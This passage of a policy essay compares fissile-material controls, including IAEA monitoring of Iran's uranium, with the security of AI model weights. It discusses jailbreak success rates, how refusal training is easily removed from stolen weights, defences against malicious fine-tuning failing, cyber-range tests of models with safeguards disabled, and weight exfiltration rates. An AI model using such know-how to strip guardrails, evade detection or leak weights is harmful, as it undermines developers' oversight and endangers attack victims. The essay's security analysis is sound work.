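Undeclared plants have been a worse problem. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraqi scientists ran a secret enrichment programme, some of it nearby. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It applies only to states that accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

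The Nuclear Suppliers Group tries to stop states from getting the plants. A few exporting countries set it up after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 member governments agree on what their companies may sell. One list covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuges, and a buyer normally has to accept IAEA safeguards to get them. A second covers ordinary industrial goods that also have nuclear uses, such as certain machine tools and strong metals.

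The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are not legally binding, and governments make exceptions to them, as they did for India in 2008. Kemp objects that export controls can also do little about what a country makes for itself. Where the controls work, they make buying slower and more expensive, though the Khan network evaded them for years.

### Iran's uncounted uranium

Until June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants, according to Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. Its safeguards could therefore establish how much uranium Iran had to within a few kilograms, even though other governments deeply distrusted Iran.

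Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and plant operating records. Iran also had 184 kg enriched up to 20% and about six tonnes enriched up to 5%. No other state that has renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT has enriched uranium to 60%.

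Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. The common statement that Iran had enough for ten bombs is based on this figure and on the assumption that Iran would enrich the material further. Holdren estimates that the same stock would be enough for 11 to 14 bombs, because he assumes that each needs slightly less material. Iran had already put about 55,000 separative work units (SWU) into this uranium, and Holdren calculates that enriching all of it to 93% would take only about 1,500 more.

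Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be working, but they probably did not destroy the uranium. The Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the stock enriched to 60% had likely survived. In February 2026 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the agency and Western governments believed much of the stock was intact.

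The attacks also stopped inspectors from counting Iran's nuclear material. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. A deal in Cairo that September set out how inspections could resume. By November, inspectors had visited many of the sites that had not been bombed, the IAEA (2025) told its governing board. The board then passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran declared the Cairo deal over the same day. A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026.

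Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, whose Russian fuel is of little use for a weapon. The June report states that the agency cannot provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, a problem that predates the bombing because Iran closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors in February 2021.

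The newest IAEA report, sent to governments on 13 November 2026, describes no improvement. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally verify material of this kind every month, but they have not seen it for seventeen months.

Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that no inspector has entered. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

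On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. They cited the agency's finding that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material. A day earlier, Iran, Russia and China had told the same meeting that inspections can fully resume only when the attacks and threats stop. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports both statements, along with an Iranian complaint that nobody has promised to keep inspectors' information out of future military planning.

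The legal duty is clear, and Grossi has said that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors away. But an attacker could use an accurate inventory to choose targets. A state that expects to be bombed therefore has a reason to hide its uranium even if it has no plans for a weapon, so outsiders can infer less from its refusal to disclose the uranium than they could in peacetime.

Fissile material is easy to control while people are making it and while inspectors are monitoring it. Afterwards this is harder because the material is compact and easy to move, and destroying a centrifuge hall from the air is much easier than finding a few hundred kilograms of uranium. Holdren estimates that a quarter of Iran's previous uranium stock and about 1% of its previous centrifuges would be enough to produce material for three weapons in four and a half months. Building the weapons would then take between a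 month and a year. Nobody outside Iran can say publicly whether it still has that much uranium or that many centrifuges.

### States that could build a bomb and did not

From 2022, Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for at least one weapon, if it enriched the material a little further. Three years later it still had no bomb, and the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. In those years, Iran's uranium supply limited it less than the lack of a decision to build a bomb. The attacks may have changed that. Holdren thinks Iran has more incentive to build a weapon now than before the war. In November 2026, Iranian members of parliament debated changing the country's nuclear doctrine and withdrawing from the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

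In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Some other countries clearly could have built one, and a shortage of fissile material cannot be what stops them today. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it held in Britain and France. The 8 to 9 tonnes it keeps at home amount to about a thousand significant quantities. Germany and the Netherlands host commercial enrichment plants, and Brazil also enriches uranium.

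One rival explanation is that many of these countries have a protector. The United States has promised to defend Japan, Germany and South Korea, which gives them less need for a bomb and lets Washington threaten to withdraw its protection if they pursue one. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the alliance was at stake, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. In 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after the defection of a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA.

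South Korea and Taiwan are usually cited as evidence for the power of alliances, but both cases also depended on the scarcity of fissile material. South Korea gave up a reprocessing plant, and Taiwan gave up a reactor. If either could have built a bomb from drawings alone, Washington would have had no purchase to block and probably much less warning.

Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that sanctions work mostly by deterring governments from starting a nuclear weapons programme. In his account, governments that depend on American trade and aid, and expect to lose them, never start one. Those that do start have little to lose or don't believe the threat, so sanctions are imposed on the hardest cases and their visible record is misleadingly poor. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme and restored it after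 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan kept enriching throughout. North Korea has tested six bombs under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. Miller's argument is convincing, though it is hard to test because countries without a programme may simply never have wanted a bomb.

Many countries without the bomb probably didn't want one. Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) sets out three kinds of motive: a threat from abroad, the interests of politicians and scientists at home, and the prestige or shame of having the bomb. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) compared countries over several decades and found that those with a lasting enemy and frequent military disputes were much more likely to seek the bomb. All three motives can weaken. Argentina and Brazil ran rival nuclear programmes until civilian governments replaced their military rulers,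 and they then agreed to inspect each other's plants. South Africa enriched its own uranium, built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as its wars in the region ended and white rule neared its end.

Iraq is the case that scarcity of fissile material explains best. Saddam Hussein had the motive, the money and several thousand staff. After Israel bombed his French-built reactor in 1981, he turned to secret enrichment. When the Gulf War ended the programme about a decade later, Iraq had spent a very large amount of money and still had not made enough material for one bomb. Bad management also contributed, as Kemp suggests, so scarcity is not the whole explanation. Libya's case is similar, but its organisation was even weaker.

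Premise 2 is probably wrong if it means that scarce material is the main reason there are nine nuclear states and not twenty-five. Lack of motive and American protection account for more of the countries that could have built a bomb but didn't. Still, a government builds a bomb only if it wants one enough to accept the expense and the risk, and the need for fissile material raises both. The Nth Country design took only the salaries of a few physicists, while producing fissile material takes a new industry that other governments can detect and punish. A mild wish for a bomb is not enough to justify that. If building a bomb had taken no more than designing one, some of the governments that were never very interested might have built one as a precaution. Nobody can test this, but it is a reason not to credit all the restraint to a lack of desire.

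The need for fissile material only delays a government that wants the bomb badly and can keep its programme going. It held up the Soviet Union for most of four years. Pakistan took about a decade after the theft of the centrifuge drawings to reach the point where it could probably build a weapon. North Korea first tested a bomb twenty years after its reactor started up. Delays this long can outlast a government's motive, and for some countries they did, so those countries never built a bomb. Libya's leader decided that he would rather have trade with the West, and Argentina's generals fell from power.

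### Groups that cannot make their own

No terrorist group has an enrichment plant or a reactor, and a group probably could not run either without a state noticing. It would therefore have to steal fissile material, buy it or get it from a government.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much the need for fissile material matters. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, trained scientists and at least several hundred million dollars. Its leaders looked for nuclear weapons in Russia and bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where members tested for uranium. They gave up and instead made the nerve agent sarin, whose ingredients they could buy. They released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan at about the same time and apparently got nothing usable.

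Groups like these are held back more by the security around fissile material than by its scarcity. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that there are more than 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, nearly all held by governments. A group would need a few tens of kilograms at most. Guarded material has evidently been stolen before. In December 1994 police in Prague seized 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of a significant quantity, from a parked car. It was one of several such seizures after the Soviet Union broke up.

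Governments have since made fissile material harder to get. The United States and Russia have taken back highly enriched uranium from research reactors around the world, and more than thirty countries that once had some now have none. No group is publicly known to have ever held enough for a bomb. Lack of skill may be part of the reason, and so may lack of interest, since most terrorists have done what they wanted with guns and ordinary explosives. But Aum had the interest, the money and at least some of the skill, and it still made no real progress toward a bomb.

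Groups and weak states could not make fissile material however long they had, so the need for it almost entirely prevents them from building a bomb, as long as other states guard their own supplies. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for these groups and weak states. They could not train a leading AI model either, so they also have the most to gain from a stolen copy, provided that the copy is all they need.

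## What can someone do with a copy of a model's weights?

Premise 3 is that copying the weights costs almost nothing and that whoever has the copy has the capability directly. The first claim is true as a matter of arithmetic. Whether the second is true depends on what the holder wants to do. Besides the model, the holder needs much less to break into a company's network than to grow a pathogen or build a better model.

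### Copying the file

Suppose a model has one trillion weights, also called parameters, and each takes up 8 bits, or one byte. The file is then about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves it in

8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or a little over 13 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours.

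Real models are roughly this large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. That is roughly 4.5 bits per parameter, since developers can store the numbers less precisely to save space. The same fast link would transfer it in 21 minutes.

Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only another hard drive to make a second copy, whereas each additional bomb needs its own uranium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* identifies how fast AI can spread as the key difference from nuclear technology, and suggests that treaties like those that worked for arms control may be too slow for AI.

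### Why nobody can recall the copies

The United States and Russia could remove highly enriched uranium from research reactors by taking back the fuel. Recovering stolen model weights doesn't offer the same assurance, because the person who returns them may have kept another copy, and no inspection can prove otherwise. That copy could be on a drive in a drawer, where it gives off no heat or radiation. The weights also contain nothing that would notify the developer when someone runs them.

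Websites can take down the copies they host, as some did at Meta's request after the LLaMA leak, but this doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. Automated searches for the file don't help much either, because changing the weights slightly produces a different file that behaves almost identically.

A leak is permanent, but some of its dangers fade. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stolen stock will be as useful to a bomb maker in fifty years as it is today. A leaked model stays as it was while newer ones appear, and software companies gradually fix the flaws it can exploit. Biological dangers fade less, because people can't be patched like software. A model that could help someone make a pathogen this year could probably still do so in ten years.

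### What a copy adds to hosted access

While a model stays on a company's own computers, the company can limit how people use it, as OpenAI does with its Astra models. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its guardrails. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts that sought forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sets the model to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky, and it monitors more of what those users do.

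A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be much protection on its own. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but persistence still helps. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the testers asked again a few times. Each attempt on OpenAI's computers gives the company a chance to notice the user and close the account, whereas someone with a copy can keep trying indefinitely.

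Hosted access does not reliably prevent misuse. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, and all were vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Attackers also buy access from illegal resellers, which hides them from the developer. But a developer that discovers a jailbreak can fix it for every user at once. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access, so developers permanently lose these safeguards when they release the weights. A leak has the same effect, at least for whoever has the copy.

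### Removing the guardrails

Developers train models to refuse some requests, but the results of that training are stored in the same weights as everything else a model has learned. Further training can therefore remove the refusals while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. People post versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed on the same public sites as the originals, though some of these perform worse at ordinary tasks.

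Some models have safeguards so weak that there is little need to remove them. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still hosting it and found that the guardrails did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

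Researchers have tried to build guardrails that survive further training. A common method is to simulate attacks while training the model and adjust the weights until its refusals hold. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries this on a larger scale. Defences of this kind have a poor record. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat them.

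Defences have also been hard to compare because each research group chose its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by testing 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for fairly small models. The filtering hardly reduced the models' general abilities, and it made them resist later training on the missing subject for much longer than other defences did. But the models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it with a question, so the method helps most against people who don't already have the right documents. It would probably work less well for hacking, because writing good software requires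 a lot of knowledge about how software fails.

All these defences have to be in the model before it leaks. A company that offers only hosted access can rely on filters and monitoring that run alongside the model, but these don't restrict someone who runs a stolen copy of the weights. The company may also have versions that refuse fewer requests, which a thief would presumably prefer. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI has such a version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security specialists.

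### What a copy lacks

A copy does not receive the developer's later improvements, and at the present pace it falls behind newer models within months. Someone who stole GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI released it in July 2026 would have had a new model, but in November that model failed every attempt at a hacking test that GPT-6.2 Astra passed every time.

Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, a thief who steals a leading closed model gains about half a year before anyone can download an equally good hacking model for free. Fuchs's drawings similarly saved the Soviet Union perhaps a year or two. But AISI warns that its result does not show whether open-weight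 models will match the big jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026, so the thief's advantage could last longer.

A thief also lacks the developer's software and staff. Running a very large model requires software that splits it across many chips, and using it for long tasks requires more software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. Much of this software is free for published models, but someone who steals an unpublished model may have to write or steal some of it.

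The developer's engineers also have tacit knowledge of how the model behaves and what to do when it fails. A rival AI company with a copy of the weights would lack that knowledge, but its staff have similar experience, so the gap would probably delay it by weeks rather than years. A small group might be more like Libya, which had Khan's drawings and parts but not the organisation to use them. The group would also have to find the chips to run a model of this size.

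### Cyberattack

Hacking is the clearest case for premise 3. The target is a computer, the work consists of typing commands and writing programs, and a model can do both. Apart from the chips it runs on, the model needs only a connection to the target.

Until recently, models were not good enough for a copy of the weights to matter much. In 2025, RAND, an American research institute, gave volunteers the best chatbots of that August and a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the player breaks into a prepared system. The volunteers had eight hours for the harder challenges and almost never solved them, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

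Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that RAND repeated the exercises with Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. The volunteers in 2025 had to carry out the chatbot's advice themselves, but in 2026 the model did the work, so "directly" is a fair description only of the 2026 test.

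AISI's tests are harder because the model has to get through a whole simulated company network, or cyber range. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack route deliberately built in. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3, which anyone could download by late July, completed it in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

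Price is only a minor obstacle. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the internal network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build, and AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time.

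Three OpenAI models attempted it, and AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen on its ranges before. They formed ideas about possible weaknesses, tested them and built their own tools.

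AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from models run with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results are therefore a better guide to what a thief could do with a copy of the weights than to what a member of the public can do with the models. AISI also kept the internet off throughout, so the models could not look up methods or download tools during the attack.

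Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automatic defences, but no security staff were watching it. AISI also mistakenly gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start. The models had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold, so the test shows much more about moving through a network than about getting into one. As Thesis9 notes, the range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

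In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found clearer limits. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This may not contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations probably define a hardened target differently, and Irregular's models may not have had a similar head start. Irregular also tested how well models evade detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though it was better at attacking networks. If that holds more widely, an alert security team is a real obstacle to someone with a stolen model.

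Real attacks have so far been less impressive than the tests. The NCSC said in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, partly because attackers could combine ready-made hacking programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, although the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

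Premise 3 therefore holds almost in full for cyberattack. The remaining obstacles depend on the victim, who may have fixed the flaws or may be using an equally good model to look for them. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that measure only attack leave out the help models give defenders. A hospital with old software and no security staff will not benefit much from that help.

### Biology

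A model cannot grow a pathogen by itself. Someone has to get the starting material, use suitable equipment and do the laboratory work, often many times. Aum Shinrikyo had its own laboratories and tried to make biological weapons, but when it sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo in 1993, there were no known casualties.

Models can already provide a great deal of information that could help such a group. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models far surpassed researchers with doctorates in some aspects of chemistry and biology. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Jasper Götting and colleagues, asks about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists answered 22% of the questions in their own specialities correctly, and OpenAI's o3 answered 44% correctly. A copy without guardrails would also answer the questions that a hosted model refuses, which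 in biology may be the most important ones.

But testing with questions is a poor substitute for testing with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a more direct test, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with little experience a series of laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

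The models may still have helped. People using them did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a model made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

Today's models may do better than earlier ones. RAND's 2025 result on hacking was just as reassuring, but it held for less than a year. It changed because models were allowed to carry out the attack themselves, which is much harder in a laboratory. A biologist can hand some of the work to other companies or robots, but each step adds people or machines outside the attacker's control. Progress in biology may therefore lag behind progress in hacking, although nobody knows by how much.

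Models might also make tacit knowledge less of a barrier. Unlike a document, a model can suggest what went wrong when given a description of a failed experiment. The user still has to practise, but may avoid repeating the same mistake for months.

The physical barrier to making biological weapons is weaker than the one for nuclear weapons. Most of the equipment has ordinary uses in medicine and research, and many companies sell it. The closest thing to a chokepoint is the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders and customers, though not all do. Accounting doesn't work as it does for uranium, because microbes multiply. Someone could take a tiny sample without visibly changing the laboratory's stock, which makes a pathogen more like a file of weights than like plutonium.

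For biology, premise 3 is partly true. The copy supplies advice that a hosted model would withhold, but an attacker would still need to get the materials and do the work. Developers and government institutes are nevertheless worried, and consider a large terrorist attack with AI help a credible possibility, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026. The paper covers chemical and cyber attacks as well as biological ones. A modest increase in the chance of a successful attack still matters if the attack could cause an epidemic.

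### AI research

A stolen model could also help whoever has it build better models, by writing code, proposing ideas and running experiments. Aschenbrenner was thinking of something similar when he compared the theft of future models to the theft of finished bombs. But AI research also takes a lot of computing power, which a copy of the weights does not provide.

The final training of a model is only part of the expense of developing it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Most of that went to research and development. Only a minority of the research and development spending went to the final training of models that the company released, and the rest paid for experiments and for training that never led to a product.

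A thief can skip the training that produced the stolen model, but still needs computing power to train the next one. Suppose they have 1,000 advanced chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for chips that were new in 2023. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would occupy all of them for 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about nine and a half months, leaving none free for experiments.

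A good enough model might make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for evidence of this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, research labour and computing power could replace each other, so a laboratory with many extra researchers could get by with fewer chips. In the second version, which accounted for the growth in the size of the leading models, labour and computing power were each of little use alone. The data did not settle which version is right.

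Even the more favourable version gives a thief less than it seems to, because the stolen model needs chips to do research. A chip that is running a copy of the model can't be used for the experiments that copy proposes. Human researchers have to be paid, but they leave all the chips free for experiments.

Premise 3 hardly holds in AI research for a small group. It is more nearly true of a government or company that already has tens of thousands of chips and a weaker model, since stealing the weights could bring it level with the leader and save it the cost of getting there. Such a rival would be in almost the reverse of the Soviet position in 1945, because it would already have the scarce input, the chips, and lack only the weights.

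The nuclear barrier was highest for groups like Aum. Leaked weights could help such groups most with hacking, where they need the fewest other resources, and least with AI research. All of a model's abilities are in the same file, so a developer can't limit a leak to the less dangerous ones. Its security therefore has to be strong enough to guard against the use with the fewest remaining obstacles, which is currently cyberattack.

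## How long can weights be kept secret?

General Groves valued secrecy as a way to gain time, and secrecy about weights makes most sense for the same purpose. A developer has sole access to a capability until someone steals the weights, a rival imitates the model by distillation (training on its outputs), or a rival independently builds something as good. Even perfect security for the weights achieves little once anyone can download an equally good model elsewhere.

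Under premise 4, this period has to make up for the lack of any material barrier.

### What it takes to stop a thief

Most discussion of this problem uses a scale from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). The report sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
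|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the best spy agencies | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

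The report lists 38 distinct ways to get at the weights, according to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote it. Many have little to do with hacking. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* cites examples from the report, including bribery, extortion, getting a spy hired, an armed break-in and a military takeover.

Even SL5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write detailed requirements for that level, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

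Developers don't publish which security level they have reached, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, can give only a personal estimate. The speaker also says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines and laptops, a practice that will probably become rarer.

Anthropic came fairly close to publicly stating its security level in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said its new protections should stop criminal groups and most corporate spies, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and governments that target the company specifically. That is roughly SL3, except for the gap in protection against insiders. The company may have improved its security since then.

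Nevo argues that market forces alone won't produce SL5. One likely reason is that a company whose weights are stolen loses some sales, while other people bear most of the harm if the thief uses the weights to attack a hospital. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security.

### What intruders have reached so far

As far as is publicly known, no one has stolen the weights of a leading developer's closed flagship model. The known incidents involved smaller companies, weights that their developer had already shared, or something other than weights.

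LLaMA's weights leaked in March 2023 without anyone breaking into Meta. The company had already sent the file to many outside researchers, one of whom presumably passed it on about a week after the model was announced. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral AI's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Someone did break into NovelAI, a small company, in October 2022, and its image-generating models ended up online.

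In April 2026, outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private Discord chat were using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

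Nothing in the account suggests that the group copied the weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. David Lindner, a security executive, told the magazine that China must already have breached the model too. He gave no evidence for this, but his claim that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access is more plausible.

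In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI's systems, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They used Claude Opus 5 to link two flaws. One was in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, and the other was in OpenAI's own login system (The Hacker News, 2026). Together, the flaws let the researchers take over employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts and reach an internal code repository.

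Three researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's account to propose a change to the company's code, according to an account quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the work took less than 72 hours. None of these accounts mentions weights, and outsiders can't tell how much further a hostile intruder would have had to go to find them. Still, an attack that takes three people a few days is modest on RAND's scale.

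A hacker got into an OpenAI staff discussion forum in April 2023. Executives chose not to announce it because the hacker had not accessed information about customers or partners, according to TheBlaze. The public learned of the breach from the New York Times more than a year later.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that no weights have been stolen. A company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, or may notice and say nothing. A spy agency that had stolen a model would also keep quiet. Insiders can go undetected for a long time. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, spent about a year uploading confidential files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account before Google found out.

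### Would wartime security be enough?

Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its armed guards, censored mail and desert laboratory. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) infers from this that even if an AI developer raised its security to the level of Los Alamos, its key ideas would probably still reach rivals roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough.

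The Soviet record fits both ends of that range. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the British report on whether a bomb was feasible in September 1941, about two months after the report was finished. Moscow learned only in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, two years after American chemists had isolated the element.

Ord concludes that developers can't race ahead and leave safety research until just before they reach very powerful AI. Rivals would be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time for it.

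Ord also raises the main objection, that only the Soviet Union spied this well. It had built its networks before the war, and many of its agents believed in communism and took offence at being offered money. Ord guesses that spying will stay effective anyway, and that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers much as communism did. That seems plausible for AI, since many researchers already believe that models should be public.

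A leaked idea also helps a rival only if the rival reads and understands it. American physicists openly published their discovery of neptunium, the step before plutonium, and Soviet scientists noticed the article only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium. AI companies read each other's work much more closely than that.

Ord's inference is about ideas, and weights are easier to guard in some ways. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that someone can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Weights are one file, which a company can keep in a few guarded places.

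The file is also enormous. One Soviet estimate put the total haul of the atomic spies at 10,000 typed pages. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 30 megabytes, while a model with a trillion one-byte weights is over 30,000 times as large. A company can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data leaves its data centres, which Anthropic said in 2025 it had begun to do. If a thief could slip out only one megabit per second unnoticed, the terabyte would take

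8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 93 days. A third of the bomb's secrets would have been useful to Moscow, but a third of a model's weights is close to useless. The thief therefore has to stay hidden until nearly the end, or carry out a hard drive.

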